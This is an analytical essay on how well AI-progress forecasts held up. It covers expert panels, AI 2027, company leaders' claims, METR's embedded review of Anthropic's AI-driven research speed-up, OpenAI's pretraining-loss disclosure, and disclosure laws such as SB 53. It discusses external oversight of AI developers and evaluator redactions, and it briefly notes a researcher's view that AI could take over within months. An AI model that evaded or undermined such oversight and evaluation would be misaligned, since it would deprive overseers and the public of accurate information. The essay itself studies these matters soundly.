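On FrontierMath, the LEAP panelists were much further off than the readers, even though they answered later. The readers' median forecast for the end of 2025 was almost exactly right. Todd was more bullish than most of his panel, but by the end of 2025 the actual score had already passed his forecast for the end of 2026. The readers did worst on revenue, where the true figure was nearly double their median.

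The respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise the danger ratings it gave its own models, which is close to predicting an insider's judgment. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for the model's ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings went up. The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, averages the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, counting an event that happens as 1. Lower is better. The median respondent scored (0.4² + 0.35² + 0.7²)/3, or about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to conclude much, but access to the company's own tests would clearly have helped with this type of question.

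The scenario *AI 2027* was also fairly accurate, but it predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July they revised the figure to about 75%, and by October Todd was citing a range of 70% to 90%.

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions, but they published each one with its outcome so that others could check. Their result depends somewhat on how the predictions are averaged, and also on which prediction is graded. They averaged within categories first and got 65%, but a simple average of the individual predictions gives 75%, even on the February data. Time horizons moved at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the model behind the scenario, but at 0.66 times the pace of the originally published curve,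 which contained an error.

The scenario, which many people considered extreme, overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, predicting 85% by mid-2025 when the best score was 74.5%. But it underestimated revenue, slightly at first and later by a lot. It predicted $18 billion for OpenAI, when the actual figure was about $20 billion. Todd notes that it had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

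Kokotajlo's former job at OpenAI probably doesn't explain this accuracy, since the technical forecasts he made before joining also held up. Nardo attributes such successes to "taking log-linear graphs seriously even if they sound sci-fi". On a log-linear graph, each step up the scale multiplies the quantity by the same amount, so a quantity that doubles every year makes a straight line. Forecasting this way means extending the line and believing the result. Most people didn't do this, although anyone with public data can.

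### Forecasts that started from old numbers

Some errors do come from missing information, and in a few cases it is possible to estimate how much.

When LEAP's eighth survey opened on April 20, 2026, the longest measured time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff had been using since February 24. The experts' median forecast for December was slightly above the measured time horizon of a model that Anthropic was already using internally when the survey opened.

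The old starting point may explain most of the panelists' error. About 8.4 months remained between April 20 and the end of the year. If the time horizon doubled every seven months, as METR originally estimated, 1.5 hours would grow to 1.5 × 2^(8.4/7), or about 3.4 hours, which is the experts' median. Starting from 3.1 hours, the same doubling time gives about 7 hours. Todd forecast 6 hours, and in October he thought this was on track. If the panelists reasoned in roughly this way, knowing one more test result would have corrected most of their error.

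The error in revenue forecasts, by contrast, was mostly about growth, which no one inside or outside the companies could simply look up. The AI Digest did give its readers an outdated baseline of $4.7 billion, because the OpenAI part came from August 2024. The correct total for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple each year, and Epoch AI calculates that even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion. Revenue actually grew about 4.8 times.

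*AI 2027* also had problems with its starting estimates. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, later found that AI was contributing less to software research than the scenario had projected, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of its contribution in early 2025. They also weren't confident whether any developer had done a much larger training run since GPT-4.5. These are two of the quantities developers know best, and the two forecasters struggled to establish even their past values.

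### Company employees compared with other experts

Surveys have found little sign that employees of AI companies forecast differently from everyone else, as they should if private knowledge strongly affected expectations. *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of its panel, compared the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals. Only 32 of 408 comparisons were statistically significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce about 20.

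However, this is weak evidence about insiders. Of the 76 industry respondents, 20 worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and Nvidia mainly makes chips. The other 56 worked elsewhere, so the group's average could have hidden a real difference among the 20.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela et al., 2026) compared forecasts from employees of organizations that build frontier models with those of academic economists, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and annual US GDP growth of 2.5%. Differences between groups were small compared with the disagreement within them.

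Suppose, for example, that insiders expect some advance in 2029 on average and outsiders expect it in 2031, but answers within each group have a standard deviation of six years. If the groups are the same size, group membership explains only about 3% of the variation in answers. A randomly chosen insider would give an earlier date than a randomly chosen outsider only about 59% of the time. A reader would therefore learn much more from knowing which insider made a forecast than from knowing only that the forecaster was an insider.

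The sample was small, with only 52 AI industry and policy experts combined, alongside 69 economists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public, according to beSpacific's summary of the paper, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. The questions were also largely about the economy. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed mostly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. Access to an unreleased model would not settle that disagreement. The forecasts are for 2030 and 2050, so nobody knows yet which group was right.

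In May 2025 Amodei said that AI could raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. The median employee in the survey, however, expected fairly ordinary economic growth. If company secrets were the main reason for forecasts like Amodei's, staff who know some of those secrets would probably tend to make similar forecasts. The difference suggests that leaders' economic forecasts are based in good part on something other than secret information, although the staff who answered may have known few of the secrets.

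### What company leaders predicted

The best-documented prediction by a company leader is Amodei's, from March 10, 2025. According to the transcript in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he said "I think we'll be there in three to six months", referring to a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code". He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI was writing "essentially all of the code". The deadline for the first prediction was September 10. Many people who repeated the second left out the word "may".

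He did not say whose code he meant. For the world as a whole, the prediction clearly failed. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, read it charitably as a claim about Anthropic and still judged it false. In October 2025, Greenblatt believed that AI wrote about 90% of the code on a minority of teams and roughly 50% across the company, counting lines that engineers merged into shared code. If scripts that people ran once and threw away were also counted, the share was probably closer to 90%.

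Amodei said in an interview that fall that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When the interviewer asked if he meant all the company's code, he said it was true on many teams, but not uniformly. Journalists mostly reported the first answer. Amodei could have had somebody at Anthropic look up the figure, so a lack of access doesn't explain that answer. An outsider who talked to employees and thought carefully about definitions seems to have described the company more accurately than its chief executive did when speaking without preparation.

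Amodei's prediction was wrong mainly about timing. In January 2026, Nolan reported in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, had written no code himself for more than two months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the company-wide share at more than 80% of merged code as of May 2026. That was 14 months after the prediction, and the wording suggests that the share was still below 90%. Greenblatt had expected the prediction to take nine to 15 months to come true on a reasonable definition. He estimated that he would have outperformed Amodei by a little over one bit, which means he would have given slightly more than twice as much probability to what actually happened. That margin is modest, given that critics often treat the prediction as absurd.

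Other leaders missed by more. In December 2024 Elon Musk wrote that it was "increasingly likely" that AI would exceed the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. Several of the largest claims cannot be judged yet. Sam Altman said in January 2025 that artificial general intelligence would "probably" arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 that he was 70% or 80% confident that models would be as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in many fields within two, three or maybe four years, which means by March 2029 at the latest.

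Amodei also recalled that in 2019 he and his colleagues had predicted models that would earn billions of dollars within five years, help people write code and converse like human beings. All of this happened, but he was recalling the prediction afterwards, and a fair assessment of their accuracy would require a list of everything they expected in 2019.

Leaders' overall record depends on who picks the predictions and how they score them. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks the "loudest" claims about AI, had settled five by September 2026 and counted only one as correct, the gold medal at the mathematical olympiad. Three of the four misses were by Amodei, Musk and Altman. This is compatible with Todd's verdict that leaders were only slightly too optimistic, because a forecast can miss its deadline by a small margin. If a leader predicts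 ten events within six months and each takes nine, she gets none out of ten when scored by deadline, but her forecasts are still useful to anyone who knows to add three months.

A forecast's wording affects its rating just as much. The Ledger counts Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 as a miss. Lifland and Kokotajlo made a similar prediction, that AIs in 2025 would function more like employees, and judged it fairly accurate.

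Professional surveys can have this problem too. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported that LEAP's average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. It corrected the report after readers pointed out that the question had asked what share of panelists would choose that description in 2030. An expert can be nearly certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid", so the answer isn't the probability that progress will be rapid.

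### Whether accuracy came from private knowledge

The evidence doesn't show that company leaders' forecasts were the most accurate, or that secret information was the reason if they were. Leaders made few predictions that can be scored. They also chose the subjects and dates themselves and could drop a subject when it stopped looking good, whereas panel members all had to answer the same questions. Comparing the two groups requires translating leaders' remarks into forecasts. *Introducing LEAP* tried this for the Millennium Prize problems and found it unclear what Amodei's prediction implied.

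Many of the scored questions also concerned public results, such as the best published score on a benchmark. An employee who has seen the next model's score has an advantage on such a question, but usually only in the months before its release. The panels' worst errors were about the pace of progress, which some outsiders predicted well using only public data.

Todd gives two main reasons why his own forecasts of AI progress were too slow. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't fully grasped that on a steady logarithmic trend, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. He had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, without joining an AI company, and says his forecasts were more accurate afterwards.

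An insider could have made more accurate forecasts just by expecting fast progress, without using any inside information. Suppose outsiders who expect slow progress forecast dates that are on average 12 months too late, outsiders who expect fast progress are four months too late, and insiders, nearly all of whom expect fast progress, are three months too late. Comparing insiders with the typical outsider, who expects slow progress, would suggest that inside access improves forecasts by nine months, but the difference is only one month when insiders are compared with outsiders who also expect fast progress.

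Asking people when they expect human-level AI is also not enough to measure their outlook. The AI Digest respondents who expected it by 2030 made more aggressive forecasts for FrontierMath, but they were no more accurate than the rest over the whole survey. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-run questions had almost no correlation with people's views on existential risk. Someone who doubts that benchmarks measure what matters can expect scores to rise sharply and still think human-level AI is decades away. A fair comparison would match insiders with outsiders who had made similar forecasts on the same sort of question.

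### A test that would separate the two

A better test would ask insiders and outsiders the same questions, written by a neutral organization. The questions could resemble the predictions Greenblatt has requested from Anthropic, which would cover the next three to 12 months and have clear criteria. Some should concern the developer's unreleased models, such as the highest score any of them will have reached by a certain date. The developer would have to agree to reveal the answers afterwards.

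The organizers would first record everyone's forecasts based on public information. They would then brief a randomly chosen half of the participants on the developer's internal results, under a confidentiality agreement, and ask everyone to forecast again. Random selection should give the two halves similar outlooks, so any consistent difference in accuracy between them would come from the information. Differences among the unbriefed participants would show how much outlook matters by itself.

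Asking about rival companies would help explain any advantage existing employees have over outsiders. Anthropic employees can learn little about Google's next model from Anthropic's secrets. If they beat outsiders by about as much on questions about Google as on questions about Anthropic, their advantage probably comes from outlook or general skill. If they are much better than outsiders only on questions about Anthropic, private knowledge is the more likely explanation.

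The main difficulty is that the organizers would need to brief more outsiders than any developer would share its secrets with. Suppose individual errors have a standard deviation of 12 months and the briefing improves forecasts by 2.5 months on average. The organizers would then need around 360 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level.

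AI forecasters could make the test practical. Alexander reports that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialized forecasting systems that equal or beat top humans. Two copies of the same model would answer the same questions, but only one would have the internal documents. The copies would start with the same skill and outlook. If their errors differ by 2.5 months on average, with a standard deviation of three months from question to question, about 14 independent questions would be enough to detect the difference. The developer could run the test on its own computers and publish only the scores.

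Independent questions would be hard to find because an unexpected acceleration would affect nearly every forecast about AI at once, so the organizers would probably have to repeat the test over several years. They would also need a model with no internal material in its training data, and someone other than the developer would have to choose which documents it saw. Alexander also notes that researchers don't yet know how well AI forecasters handle less traditional questions.

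A developer could run a smaller version now, using past events. It could take a model trained only on data from before February 24, 2026, and give one copy the public time horizons and the other the results from the first internal tests of Claude Mythos Preview. Both copies would then forecast the longest time horizon at the end of 2026, the question LEAP's experts answered from a starting point of 1.5 hours.

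## What outsiders learned when Anthropic and OpenAI opened their records

In the fall of 2026, METR's staff spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal records and published their conclusions. This is the closest anyone has come to the test just described. It lacked random selection of participants and a matched group without access to the records, but there is some evidence of what outsiders believed beforehand. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

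### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The assessment ran from August 12 to October 29, took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and included interviews with around 15 Anthropic employees, according to Bot Mutiny. METR also received measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, training compute figures, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR learned when each model became available to most employees. METR could therefore place a model that was never publicly released on the same timeline as the released ones.

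METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's scores for them. Anthropic could decline individual requests for data. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about this.

Anthropic did not pay METR, which is funded by donations, but gave it free use of its models for the work. One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, point out that Anthropic was preparing its stock market listing at the time. A finding of rapid progress might have pleased investors, though it could also have drawn regulators' attention.

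### How the index measures the pace

METR's main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index uses a method from Ho and colleagues that gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness a. The model's expected score on the benchmark is 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D))), so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should get half the tasks right. Analysts choose all these values together to best fit the actual scores.

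Small gains near the top of a benchmark can therefore raise the index more than larger gains near the middle. With a steepness of 0.1, a rise from 50% to 60% adds about four index points, while a rise from 98% to 99% adds seven. METR noted that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly close to their maximum, which makes the newest models' index scores more sensitive to small differences in benchmark results.

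In METR's main analysis, Anthropic's index scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a forum thread that replots METR's graph, gives the recent pace as about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier pace of about 15.

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa reports that other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The estimate also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

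Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They based this on the index and other evidence, some of it not public. How far the gains extend to less clearly defined work remains uncertain.

The internal models' scores did not change the measured pace much. Mowshowitz notes that an earlier Anthropic system card had already put the acceleration at about 1.7 times, and that the newer internal models raised this to 1.9. But the internal scores made it much less plausible that progress had jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued as before. Someone who saw only the public models could still argue this.

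A jump could still explain some of the acceleration. dprkay fitted the trend in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a pace 1.63 times the earlier one also matched the data quite well. If so, the recent pace is still much faster than the old one, but a forecaster who extends METR's line would be treating a single improvement as part of a continuing trend. The internal scores that Anthropic published in December rose by 10.5 points between August and November, compared with the roughly seven points expected at a pace of 29 points a year. Three scores can't establish a trend, but they don't suggest that progress had slowed.

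### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It thought causes besides AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. By October 2026 it guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but it called this judgment substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff did not agree on the figure.

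Some of the interviews suggest how AI could have this effect. One researcher told METR that implementing an idea used to take a day or two, so people skipped some experiments, and that with AI's help they now tried far more ideas. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life".

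Anthropic's staff also answered informal emoji polls on Slack. In October they said, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. It also differs from the research speed-up, since a researcher who sets up an experiment 12 times faster may still wait just as long for the result.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out how the two numbers could both be right. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. If algorithms and training compute had each contributed half of past progress, and compute kept growing at its old rate, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If algorithms had contributed two-thirds, the figure would be 2.5 times. Cotra used a range of two to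 three to allow for uncertainty.

Researchers also need compute for their experiments. If labor and experiment compute matter equally, the rate of algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of labor when compute is fixed, so tripling the rate requires nine times the labor. This gives a range of four to nine times. Cotra raised the estimate to about ten because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. That is surprisingly close to the 12 times in the polls, but the calculation assumes that AI caused the whole acceleration, which weakens the agreement as evidence.

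An outsider could have made a rougher estimate months earlier. In July, Kwa (2026), another METR researcher, used Anthropic's announcement that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. He assumed that a line of code was worth as much as before, and every standard economic model he tried implied that researchers' effective output had more than doubled. Some of his METR colleagues disagreed. In Cotra's model, only doubling output would not have been nearly enough to double progress, so outsiders could infer from the public code figures that progress had accelerated, but not by how much.

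### Two versions of the same risk report

METR's access also let it compare what Anthropic published with what it wrote privately. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely to be too high than too low. It then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using the private figures, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one leading indicator. It thought that calling the result roughly two, instead of less than two, would have informed readers better.

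The public statement was compatible with the private estimate, but also with much lower ones. Someone who believed, as Greenblatt had, that the speed-up was between 1.15 and 1.3 could read it and see no reason to change their mind. The public got better evidence in September, when Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5.

A factor of two matters because Anthropic uses it as a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safety measures it will take as its models improve. According to Cotra, Anthropic crosses the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thought it already had, based on METR's findings.

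In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

METR had found a different problem with the previous report, from February. METR (2026) agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but did not think Anthropic's evidence established this. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report. It agreed because of later evidence that was available outside the company, including its own tests of the model.

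### What readers have to take on trust

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's assessment. METR could disclose where the redactions mattered, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic removed key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder who oversees its scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He defended the redactions by citing commercial sensitivity and the risk of speeding up rivals, the same reasons Anthropic later gave a British parliamentary committee.

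Readers can check some of the argument about the pace of progress, since METR published the index scores and people like dprkay can fit other lines to them. They can check much less about the cause of that pace because, as Cotra notes, METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI are among the redacted material. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but its analysis of bottlenecks is missing too. In one quotation, an Anthropic researcher gives a favored explanation for something in the data, but the public text identifies it only as a "redacted non-AI factor".

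Forecasters therefore have the least evidence on whether AI is causing the acceleration and whether anything will stop it, the two questions that matter most for the next few years. They can still give METR's judgment considerable weight, because METR had seen the evidence, its staff had expected less acceleration than they found, and Anthropic could remove evidence from the text but could not decide METR's conclusions. However, METR acknowledged that it might lose future access if it criticized the redactions.

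### The AI Futures Project's new dates

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts five days after METR's assessment. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts two milestones. The first is a superhuman AI researcher, reached when a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than on the best human researchers working without AI. The second is an AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

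Before METR's assessment, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the earliest dates in the group, gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Afterwards, all the forecasters thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35% to 65% chance of the second milestone before 2028. They wrote that METR's assessment was the biggest reason for the change.

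Kokotajlo's median for the first milestone therefore moved by at least a year, and his colleagues' presumably moved further, less than three months after the group published its previous forecasts. A change that large is consistent with Buck's estimate of a 2.5-month gap, because Kokotajlo would have seen the assessment if he could have looked three months ahead when he made the earlier forecast. The assessment revealed a change of pace as well as a better model.

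Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's findings that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. That is close to the factor of about 1.74 (2^0.8) that comes from crediting AI with 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale. Their scenario *AI 2027* had placed a speed-up that large five months later. Even Kokotajlo's version of their forecasting model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November 2026 below 4%.

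They then tried several ways of predicting the first milestone:

| Method | Predicted date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent growth in AI's judgment about which research to do | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the research gain from each further index point | July or December 2027 |
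| The group's full model, keeping only runs with a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The full model gives the earliest date because it allows automation to speed up progress further. Its date moves later if the runs must also match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 by November is slower than in a typical run that reaches 1.7 that month.

The methods agree fairly well, but they are not independent, because most use Anthropic's index scores, its automation figures or its employees' reports of their own productivity. If Anthropic's data exaggerate the acceleration, most of these dates are too early.

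### The case that forecasters overreacted

METR's assessment had a wide effect. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030 and that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to 12 months. Mowshowitz thinks forecasters were right to move their dates earlier, but some moved them too far. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also thinks many people should have changed their minds months before, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the acceleration all along.

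Karthik Tadepalli first wrote an explainer that largely supported METR's findings, then changed his mind. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that METR's assessment concerns only how AI speeds up AI research. People who expect superintelligence to take much longer often think that AI will struggle to learn tasks outside that field, for example because suitable data are scarce. METR's findings should not change their minds about this.

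Tadepalli also argues that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in the compute that researchers use for experiments. In a model by Greenblatt, doubling experiment compute makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast even if AI contributes nothing. Tadepalli thinks such an increase is very likely, and this argument later led him to put AI's share of the acceleration below half.

Tadepalli also doubts that AI makes researchers anything like 12 times as fast. In his explainer, he had used a figure of seven. In Greenblatt's model, a company whose researchers work seven times as fast could lose 91% of its experiment compute and still progress as quickly as it would without AI. Alternatively, it could lose 98% of its researchers, if output grows with the square root of headcount because large groups are harder to coordinate. Tadepalli suspects that Anthropic's researchers would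 reject both trades.

OpenAI asked its researchers about similar trades. The median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute, or 40% of its staff, to use the best current models instead of GPT-5.2. Both answers imply that the current models make researchers about 1.3 times as fast, which would speed up overall progress by only 10% to 12%. But GPT-5.2 was already useful for research, and the answers leave out its contribution. They also come from a different company. Tadepalli accepts that the true gain is higher than 1.3 times but doesn't think it is much higher.

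Google DeepMind's recent progress is another reason for Tadepalli's doubts. He had stopped counting DeepMind among the leading developers because he thought better internal models would keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead. DeepMind then caught up on benchmarks with its new Gemini models. Catching up should have been harder if internal models were giving Anthropic and OpenAI a decisive advantage in research. He acknowledges that DeepMind may still be behind on internal models, which outsiders can't see.

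Tadepalli's argument weakens the case for further acceleration more than the case for fast progress. The first method in the table extrapolates the recent pace, whatever caused it, and still gives a date in 2027. That date would be wrong only if the pace fell, which might happen if Anthropic had been rapidly increasing its experiment compute and could not keep doing so.

Forecasters also have to decide how far to trust a surprising measurement. Suppose a forecaster had put the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 at 4%, and thinks METR would report one 80% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it were not. After reading the assessment, she should put the probability at 0.032/(0.032 + 0.096), or 25%. The AI Futures Project's full model instead keeps only the runs in which the speed-up is real. That would be reasonable if the earlier 4% came from a poor model, which Lifland and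 colleagues think is at least partly true, but a forecaster who trusted her earlier model more should change her estimate less.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

OpenAI took a different approach on November 22, when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. OpenAI had measured how well each model predicted text from OpenAI's own codebase that it had kept out of the training data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki as saying that publication would give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood, but that the need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

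In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. If loss is measured in natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the change and about 14% a year after it. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown instead, because each further reduction in loss normally takes more compute than the last.

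The two companies' records cannot be compared directly. OpenAI's models kept improving during the years when their loss was flat, so the sevenfold acceleration in loss that followed does not mean that the models were improving seven times as fast. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.2 was little better at pretraining than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. Most of OpenAI's progress between the two models came from training done after pretraining.

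The change in February may have an ordinary explanation. In the LessWrong thread *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that it fits what people outside OpenAI already knew. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described the model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could have solved its pretraining problems, applied the accumulated research, and then used chips it already had for several larger training runs. On this account, the sharp fall in loss is partly OpenAI catching up, and the fall should slow once the accumulated ideas and spare compute run out.

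The older figures partly support this. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have similar losses, so some of the 2026 drop in loss only brought OpenAI back to the level of GPT-4.5. But later models improved well beyond that level, and OpenAI's newest internal model, which Cotra and colleagues left out of their fit, is better still.

Part of the pattern could also come from the measurements. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve was an artifact, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had only a small amount of held-out text. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens, which could affect the comparison if it did not correct for the change. But that change came almost two years before the break in the trend, so it can't easily explain the break.

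It is also unclear why loss accelerated so sharply when indexes of capability did not show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on a Swedish technology site, describes a hypothesis that METR published on December 5, which is that models may differ in how well they use multiple output tokens. Loss measures how well a model predicts the next token, whereas a reasoning model can write thousands of tokens before it answers. A model can therefore become much better at predicting the next token without improving as much at using many tokens to reach an answer. METR published this hypothesis in a research note, which it reviews less thoroughly than its full reports.

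The record is useful to forecasters mainly alongside other measurements. Kaplan writes that developers can use loss to predict how strong a model will be after pretraining, so they have an early indicator that outsiders normally lack. But outsiders also need to know what later training adds. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits reinforcement learning with much of the capability gain from GPT-4o to o3.

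OpenAI's decision also affected what Anthropic disclosed. Nathan Calvin, who had no inside information, suspected that METR had seen similar loss figures at Anthropic and that they were among the redactions. Anthropic published its own curve twelve days after OpenAI did. If Calvin was right, Anthropic released the figures within a month of treating them as too sensitive to publish, which suggests that what a company thinks it must keep secret depends partly on what its competitors have revealed.

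### What embedded evaluators may publish

Both companies now have longer-term arrangements with outside assessors. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require what it calls narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

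OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the four assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. Even without redactions, a delay would make a finding about the pace of progress less useful, because forecasters would keep relying on older estimates in the meantime.

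How much evaluators can tell the public under these terms depends on how the companies use them. For the November assessment, Anthropic's right covered any non-public information, and the company used it to remove most of the evidence METR had found most informative. But METR still revealed that Anthropic had expressed more doubt in its private risk report than in its public one, and it published the figure of 1.97. METR could also freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, even if a company disliked them.

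The terms protect an evaluator's conclusions better than its access to the evidence it needs to reach them. Anthropic ended METR's check of how the company divides its compute before METR had anything to report, so it did not need a right to redact the findings. METR now has staff inside both companies, which no employee of either company has, but it can publicly compare the two only with figures that both are willing to release.

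## What developers must disclose, and what they choose to

METR works inside Anthropic and OpenAI because both companies agreed to let it in. Laws can also require developers to disclose information on a schedule. California, New York and Illinois have passed such laws, and the European Union has a code of practice for general-purpose AI. These measures are meant to prevent catastrophes, so they help forecasters only incidentally. They also leave much to the companies' discretion, and an analysis for the California State Assembly called the state's law a "very light-touch approach".

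### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) has been in force since January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The law covers any company that has trained such a model or started to, but most of its duties apply only to companies that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

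These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, defined as risks that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. They must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days. When they deploy a new frontier model, they must also publish a transparency report or a system card that gives the model's release date and intended uses and summarizes their risk assessments.

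Under SB 53, a company deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is development or evaluation. Internal deployment therefore never triggers a transparency report, however capable the model is. But the framework must cover risks from internal use, and every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of those risks. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests.

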